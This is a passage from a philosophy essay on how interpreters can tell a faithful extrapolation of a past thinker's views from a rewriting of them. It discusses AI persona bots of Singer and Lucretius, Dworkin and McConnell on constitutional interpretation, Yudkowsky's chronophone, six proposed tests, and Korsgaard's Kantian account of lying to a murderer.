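*Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025) includes an interview with the bot by the philosopher Matti Häyry. He asked whether scientists should, as a precaution, stop experimenting on a tiny roundworm that meets some of the criteria for sentience. The bot recommended ethical scrutiny and appealed to the precautionary principle, under which we should err on the side of caution when unsure about harm. Singer thought the bot had got nothing really wrong, but its appeal to this principle puzzled him because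 he does not think utilitarians should treat it as a principle in its own right. He would also have said more clearly that the worm probably feels no pain, and he would have argued back more.

In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, Häyry then asked whether the bot might be right about where Singer's published work leads, even if Singer disagrees: "Who knows better, the man or the machine?" Häyry points out that a philosopher commenting on his old books is also interpreting them, and it is not obvious that his latest opinion should always be preferred.

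Singer (2025), in *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, replied that his one great advantage over Hegel is that he is still alive. If the bot's answer differs from his, he can say that his past writings might suggest it but that he was mistaken, and explain why. Readers can reject his reasons and prefer the bot's answer.

Häyry and Singer are discussing different claims, one about what follows from Singer's books and the other about what Singer believes on reflection. The first is a question of logic and interpretation, so Singer could be wrong about it and a well-made bot right. But Singer is the best source on his own beliefs. If his books turned out to have an unwelcome implication, he might revise them instead of accepting it, just as Kant could have narrowed his principle.

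It is also doubtful that the bot's caution came from Singer's books. Häyry had used the word "precaution" in his first question, so the bot may have picked up the idea from him. Ghose had also instructed it to always be friendly. In *Is that what I think like?*, Ghose calls this an artistic choice and describes the bot as a portrait. Singer accepts a gentle manner as a sensible default, since the bot usually cannot tell how experienced its questioner is. But a friendly Aristotle bot, talking to a student who finds slavery abhorrent, might easily concede too much, and Aristotle is not alive to object.

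### LucretiusGPT

Kelly Truelove trained LucretiusGPT on the writings of Lucretius, the Roman poet who set out the philosophy of Epicurus. The bot mostly answers questions that Lucretius never faced. Truelove asked it what Epicurus would have said about several modern thought experiments, including Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked while you lost touch with reality. The bot answered that although Epicurus held that pleasure is the highest good, he would probably refuse to enter, because the machine offers only an illusion of pleasure and he valued the truth about nature.

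Asking a persona of Epicurus about the machine is safer than asking one of Aristotle about slavery, because Epicurus left no opinion on the machine that the persona could correct. Daily Nous' *AI As History of Philosophy Tool* suggests that such bots could help us understand philosophers' ideas better and explore problems that those philosophers never considered. One of its examples is asking what objection Kant would raise to a new reconstruction of one of his arguments. A commenter adds that a bot given everything Kant wrote could answer questions about obscure texts that few people will ever read. Strasser and colleagues had a modest success of this kind when their Dennett model reminded them of relevant passages they had not thought of.

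P.D., another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that extending a historical figure's view to new topics is original philosophy inspired by that figure, and that we should not hand it over to a program. Kenny Easwaran replies that a good objection is good whoever or whatever produced it, because readers can evaluate the argument for themselves. This is right about arguments, and it would justify using a bot for rational reconstruction. But it does not support the claim that Epicurus would have given the argument, which needs evidence from Epicurus.

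In this case the evidence counts against the bot's reasoning. In his *Principal Doctrines*, Epicurus says that if fears about the heavens and death did not trouble us, we would have no need to study nature. He seems to have valued the truth about nature mainly because it brings peace of mind, which a good enough machine could supply directly. He might still have refused the machine for another reason, such as distrust of unnecessary desires. But most present-day philosophers would refuse it too, and the bot may have attributed their reason to Epicurus.

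## Tests for telling extrapolation from rewriting

Whether Kant's ranking of races contradicted his principles depends partly on how abstractly we describe what he was committed to (the "level of generality"). American lawyers have argued about the same problem for decades, because judges often have to apply an old, abstract text to practices its authors accepted.

### Abstract principles in law

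The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1868, forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that racially segregated public schools violate this guarantee. But many of the amendment's framers had voted for segregated schools. Either the Court departed from what they had enacted, or the amendment already prohibited the schools they had voted for.

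The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the second answer. He distinguished a concept, such as equality or fairness, from a conception, a particular view of what the concept requires. On his account, the framers wrote the concept of equality into law, but not their own conception of it, which allowed segregated schools. As The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* explains, he thought judges should begin with what the framers meant to say, but need not follow the results they expected.

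Dworkin argues for this in *Bork's Jurisprudence* (1990), a review of a book by Robert Bork, a judge who thought the Constitution has only the force its enactors believed it had. Dworkin imagines telling his estate agent to get the highest price she can for his house but to do nothing unfair. She thinks bluffing is unfair, and she knows he does not. He has two convictions, that she should do nothing unfair and that bluffing is fair, and she cannot act on both.

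The agent cannot solve this by finding out which conviction her client really holds, because he holds both. Dworkin also thinks it makes no sense to ask which one the client would abandon first, since the client sees no conflict between them. Even if the client has an opinion about how agents should handle such cases, she still needs a reason to follow it. She therefore has to rely on a theory of what agents owe their clients, just as a judge has to rely on a theory of how much authority the framers should have in a democracy.

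Readers of Kant can't rely on a theory of democracy in this way, because they are trying to work out what he would have thought, not carry out his instructions. The agent could telephone her client, point out the conflict and ask him to decide, even though Dworkin may be right that nothing in the client's mind settles the matter in advance. Nobody can ask a past thinker, so an extrapolator has to guess what the thinker would have decided. Evidence of how the thinker responded to similar problems helps with that guess.

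A principle that is abstract enough can also support almost any conclusion. At the most concrete level, Aristotle believed that masters may own natural slaves. More abstractly, he believed that people should live in the way that suits their nature, which condemns slavery if we combine it with our own beliefs about human nature. More abstractly still, he believed that we should act justly. Since slavery is unjust, this principle condemns it too, but the same argument would count every slave trader who believed in acting justly as an opponent of slavery.

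McConnell (1997), in *The Importance of Humility in Judicial Review*, makes a similar objection to Dworkin, whom he splits in two. The "Dworkin of Fit" lets the text, the framers' meaning and later practice rule out some interpretations. The "Dworkin of Right Answers" chooses the morally best interpretation, after describing the text and history so abstractly that they never limit his choice. McConnell found no real, important and controversial case in which fit had stopped Dworkin from reaching the result he wanted. Dworkin gave the example of a judge who believes in equality of wealth but cannot read it into the Equal Protection Clause, because it would not fit American history. No court was close to doing that, so the example shows only that fit can exclude very unlikely results.

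McConnell compares judging to a game his family plays, in which each person continues a story that the others have begun. His son Sam sometimes ignores the plot and starts talking about space aliens. His daughter Harriet interrupts the others to improve their parts, for example by telling them not to let the puppy die. McConnell objects that Harriet denies the others an equal share in the story. For attribution, the problem is that Sam did not say the puppy lives, even if it should. People who correct Kant usually do what Harriet does, trying to improve his views rather than ignoring them.

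Constitutional theorists also have a strong motive to find the right level of generality because, as McConnell has observed elsewhere, any theory implying that *Brown* was wrong loses credibility for that reason alone. He has also argued, from votes in Congress in the 1870s, that many of the amendment's supporters did think it prohibited segregated schools, though some historians dispute his evidence. If he is right, nobody needs an abstract principle to justify *Brown*, just as nobody who thinks Aristotle secretly opposed slavery needs to extrapolate his views.

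### Douglass and the Constitution

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838, at first agreed with the followers of the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, who thought the Constitution, which slaveholders had helped to write, protected slavery and refused to vote under it. He changed his mind in 1851. Schaub (2024) notes in *Frederick Douglass* that by 1849 he had already granted that the text, strictly read, was not pro-slavery, but he continued for two years to say that the founders had intended to protect slavery.

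In his 1860 Glasgow speech, *The American Constitution and the Slave*, Douglass defended his new reading against the British abolitionist George Thompson. He argued that the American people had adopted only the text. The framers had met behind closed doors, and their debates came out decades later, so the people could not have agreed to any secret understanding. In the version of the speech in Teaching American History's *The Constitution of the United States*, he adds that the preamble begins "we the people", not "we the white people". He took the clause about returning escaped persons "held to service or labour" to cover apprentices and servants who owed work under a contract, which a slave could not make.

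Douglass also relied on a rule of legal interpretation that when a law could have either an innocent or a wicked purpose, we must choose the innocent one. The rule makes sense for laws, because a government that intends to take away people's freedom ought to say so plainly. It would be a bad rule for historians, because someone who wants to know what Kant thought about Africans has no reason to presume that his opinion was innocent, and could overlook evidence that it was not by doing so.

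Douglass mostly avoided the historian's question of what the framers wanted. He said at the start that the dispute was not about whether the slaveholders among them had privately hoped to gain advantages for slavery. He later departed from this somewhat by arguing that the convention had refused to admit the idea of property in human beings, but his main argument does not depend on the framers' wishes.

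Cherry (2023), in *The Kant and Race Debate*, uses Douglass's changing views to respond to Samuel Fleischacker, who asks whether Kant's moral philosophy is racist at its core, and how we should deal with his racism when we study, teach or use that philosophy. Douglass's approach seems more helpful for the question about use. It gives us a way to adopt egalitarian words from people who did not apply them to everyone, as Mills did with Kant's. But Douglass could set the framers' beliefs aside because the Constitution got its authority from the people who adopted it, whereas a claim about what Kant would have believed has to take his actual beliefs into account.

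### A telephone to Archimedes

Even without an abstract principle, an extrapolator can lead a thinker to a chosen conclusion by selecting which arguments the thinker hears. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Archimedes's Chronophone*, imagines a telephone to Archimedes in the third century BC. It transmits the method of thinking behind our words instead of the words themselves, so Archimedes hears whatever that method would produce in his own time.

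Suppose we could send Archimedes advice through a device that replaces our words with what the same reasoning would have recommended in ancient Syracuse. If we tell him that women should have the vote because our society considers this wise, he hears that Syracuse should install a virtuous tyrant, because his society considers that wise. If we advise him to believe what enlightened people believe, he hears support for slavery, since the people Syracuse considered enlightened accepted it. Careful philosophical arguments do not help either. If we start from the conclusion that everyone should be equal before the law and look for premises that would persuade him, he hears an equally careful argument for the privileges of rich landowners.

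Yudkowsky points out that searching for arguments against slavery cannot explain how anyone first came to oppose it, because people who search for such arguments already oppose it. He writes, "If you know your desired moral destination, you are already there." Someone must have changed their mind without setting out to, as Las Casas perhaps did when he read about Portuguese raids in Africa. In a follow-up, *Chronophone Motivations*, Yudkowsky says he wants readers to consider which methods are good to follow when they do not know where those methods will lead.

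If we imagine Aristotle being persuaded by our best arguments against slavery, we are giving him our conclusion. We could instead imagine him studying the slaves around him as carefully as he studied animals, which gives him a method but leaves us unsure what he would conclude.

However, there may be no single method behind a statement, because methods have levels of generality too. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post wondered whether advice to explore space would reach Archimedes as advice to explore the sea, or as advice to do more of whatever had made Greek civilization successful, such as philosophy. The chronophone is also stricter than an extrapolation needs to be, because it blocks facts as well as conclusions. We can tell Aristotle about sunspots, as long as we say that we have.

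### Six tests

These arguments suggest the six tests below for a claim that a thinker would have changed his mind on reflection. Four adapt ideas from the literature, and two are new.

| Test | Origin |
|---|---|
| Did the interpreter fix the procedure before knowing its result? | Adapted from Yudkowsky's chronophone and Sobel's blind tasting |
| Would the thinker have accepted the procedure as a way of correcting errors? | Adapted from Skinner's maxim and Railton's worry about alienation |
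| Can the interpreter trace every change to a named fact or premise? | New |
| Does the procedure also remove views we like and keep views we dislike? | Adapted from McConnell's complaint about Dworkin |
| Do interpreters with different morals get the same result? | New, but prompted by Ross and colleagues' survey about Jesus |
| Does the procedure reproduce the thinker's known changes of mind? | Adapted from the experiment that Yakura and colleagues proposed |

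Fixing the procedure in advance prevents the rigging that Enoch suspected. Interpreters of Aristotle on slavery know which answer they want, but they can first write down which facts the idealized Aristotle will learn and which of his principles will count. They can then try the procedure on a subject where they have no preference, such as his theory of the winds. If it gives absurd results there, they should not trust it on slavery. If they choose the procedure after seeing its result, it may still be sound, but they can't count the result as a discovery.

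The test of acceptance extends to methods what Skinner said about descriptions. A method passes only if the thinker would have accepted it by the standards he actually held, not by those he would acquire through the idealization. Aristotle would probably have agreed that a telescope corrects errors about the heavens, but not that talking to slaves corrects errors about slavery. Talking to slaves is still an excellent method, but it could change Aristotle's mind about slavery only after he had changed his mind about whose opinions matter. An honest interpreter would mention both changes.

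To trace the changes, an interpreter lists every difference between the thinker's real view and the extrapolated one, along with the fact or premise that accounts for each. If two of the thinker's premises conflict, the list should include evidence about which one he would give up. If his texts support both a broad and a narrow version of a principle, the interpreter should work out the result for each.

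A list like this can show which part of an extrapolation belongs to the thinker. If Aristotle learned that slaves can deliberate, his own principles would lead him to condemn the slavery around him, but a rejection of his moral premise would be our addition.

If a procedure changes only the opinions we dislike, our dislike may be determining the result. Suppose we make Kant distrust travellers' reports because they supported his ranking of races. He also knew about the cruelty on the sugar islands only from other people's reports, so he would have less reason to condemn it. An interpreter who applies the distrust only to the ranking is applying it inconsistently.

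We may also accept results too easily when we like them. Lu-Adler notes that many writers have used Kleingeld's conclusion that Kant changed his mind to redeem him, though Kleingeld may not have intended this. A result we like is a reason to check how the interpreter chose the procedure, but it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Dworkin may have formed some of his political opinions by thinking about the Constitution, and if our moral views are better than Kant's, we should expect good reflection to remove many of the views we dislike.

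The test with different interpreters checks whether they are projecting their own views onto the thinker. Several people who disagree about the moral question could separately apply the same written procedure to work out what the thinker would say. This is hard to do for slavery, because almost everyone now opposes it, and agreement among people with the same bias is weak evidence. It would be easier for suicide or eating meat, about which people still disagree.

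A procedure for predicting what a thinker would conclude should also predict the changes of mind that we know about. An interpreter can take the thinker's opinions at one date, add what he learned afterwards, and see whether the procedure yields his later opinions. It should not predict changes that never happened. For Kant, it would have to predict his attack on colonialism without predicting that he would support votes for women. Many thinkers left too few recorded changes for a good test, and people change their minds out of fear or fashion as well as reflection. A failure therefore counts against the claim that the thinker would have reached a view, but not against the claim that his premises imply it.

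### Kant and the murderer

Kant's ban on lying is a useful example because people still disagree about lying and because his own opinion changed. In 1797 the French-Swiss writer Benjamin Constant attributed to him the view that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend is hiding in our house. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, says this was unwarranted because Kant had never defended an absolute duty of truthfulness in print. But Kant replied by defending one, arguing that a right to lie would threaten the possibility of contracts and so wrong humanity in general. Timmermann considers this argument very poor and traces it to a 1750 work by the theologian Johann David Michaelis.

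In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) builds a Kantian theory that permits lying to a murderer. She begins with two principles from the *Groundwork* that Kant believed were equivalent. One of them, the Formula of Universal Law, says that we may act only on a policy that we could also will everyone to follow. Korsgaard takes this to mean that the action must still achieve its purpose if everyone does it. Borrowing money with a false promise fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the promises. Lying to the murderer passes, because he assumes you do not know he is a murderer and so would not expect a lie even if everyone lied to murderers.

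The Formula of Humanity, which forbids using anyone merely as a means, gives a different answer. People cannot agree to a deception they do not know about, so every lie, even one told to a murderer, uses the listener's reason as a tool. To resolve the conflict, Korsgaard treats the Formula of Humanity as the ideal for everyday life and the Formula of Universal Law as a minimum that we must respect even when dealing with evil. She adapts this approach from Rawls, who distinguished principles for a perfectly just society from principles for dealing with injustice.

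Korsgaard calls her theory a "modification" of Kant's views and only reflects at the end on how far he might have agreed with it. She does not make the stronger claim that Kant would have permitted the lie if he had noticed that his two formulas conflict.

The procedure was only partly fixed in advance. Kant published the Formula of Universal Law twelve years before his reply to Constant, so nobody designed it to permit this lie. But whether it permits the lie depends on how we describe the policy. The formula forbids "lying whenever it is useful" but permits "lying to a murderer who is hiding his purpose", and most interpreters know which answer they want before they choose a description.

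Kant would have accepted his own formula as a way of correcting errors, but he might not have accepted Korsgaard's two levels. She acknowledges that he understood his theory to require us always to act as if we lived in an ideal community. Her best evidence that he might have accepted two levels is his treatment of war. He regarded peace as a condition of the highest political good, but he did not require nations to be pacifists in the meantime, and he proposed rules for fighting that kept peace as the goal. Korsgaard asks why a Kantian could not take a similar view of individuals.

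Korsgaard explains each step clearly, so it is easy to trace the change to its premises. The lie passes the Formula of Universal Law only if the murderer conceals his intentions, and she says in a note that the argument does not apply if he announces them. But according to Timmermann, the murderer in traditional versions of the story openly carries a weapon and forces the householder to answer. Korsgaard would still allow a lie in response to force, but she has to justify it as self-defence. Noticing the conflict between the formulas also would not have settled which one Kant should follow, since he could have kept the stricter formula and given up his belief that the two were equivalent.

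Korsgaard's extrapolation does better on the test of whether its procedure has unwelcome results, because it has two that few of her readers would have chosen. She imagines a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey to find suitable people to help. Her argument from the Formula of Universal Law permits lying to him to get his money, although she thinks there are other reasons not to. She also keeps Kant's view that someone who truthfully answers the murderer does not share legal responsibility for the murder.

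Interpreters disagree about the case, however. In *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, Alexander Pruss argues against Korsgaard that the Formula of Universal Law does commit Kant to his ban on lying. Timmermann rejects several attempts to soften the 1797 essay. We do not know whether these scholars disagree because their moral views about lying differ. One way to find out would be to have Korsgaard's procedure applied by people who believe, as Augustine did, that lying is always wrong.

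The strongest evidence against the extrapolation is that Kant had already considered something like the milder view and abandoned it. In the 1770s, Timmermann explains, he thought lying was wrong because it violated a tacit agreement to exchange information, which left room for untruths in extreme cases. Korsgaard quotes lecture notes from that period in which he calls a lie told to someone who would abuse the truth "a weapon of defense". By the 1790s he thought people owed truthfulness to themselves, and he allowed no exceptions. Although he wrote the 1797 essay in response to a provocation, he also condemned lying as a violation of a duty to oneself in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, which was not a reply to Constant.

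Korsgaard's theory is a plausible Kantian account of lying, but there is little reason to think Kant would have accepted it. The case that he would have dropped his ranking of races is stronger, because the ranking depended on factual claims that evidence could undermine, and because, if Kleingeld is right, he moved towards equality in the 1790s. But scholars dispute that change, and *Slavery and Kant's Doctrine of Right* (Lu-Adler 2025) points out that Kant's political philosophy gave him opportunities to criticize race-based slavery throughout the 1780s and 1790s.

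### Using moral truth as evidence

A moral realist might object that these tests exclude some of our best evidence. We can predict that a careful person multiplying 17 by 23 will get 391 by working out the answer ourselves, without studying their character. If it is equally true that slavery is wrong, perhaps we should predict that a careful Aristotle would discover this. Dworkin allows judges to reason in a related way, by looking for the best answer to the moral question that an abstract clause raises.

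The prediction about multiplication is reliable because we know that the person accepts the rules of arithmetic and that these rules lead to 391. If a realist can list similar steps from Aristotle's premises to the rejection of slavery, the extrapolation no longer needs moral truth as an input. Otherwise, the prediction depends on a general belief that reflection leads people to the moral truth. Perhaps it does eventually, but Hume and Jefferson knew their critics' objections and kept most of their opinions. The same belief would also support the same prediction about any slave trader, so the prediction would not be based on anything specific to Aristotle.

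Realists can still use moral truth as an input if they label the result as our view. They can say that slavery is wrong and that an Aristotle who knew this would reject it. That is true, but it doesn't show whether he would ever have come to know it. Similarly, Dworkin's estate agent can refuse to bluff because she thinks bluffing is unfair, and she may be right that her instructions require this. But if a buyer asks what her client thinks about bluffing, she should say that he sees nothing wrong with it.
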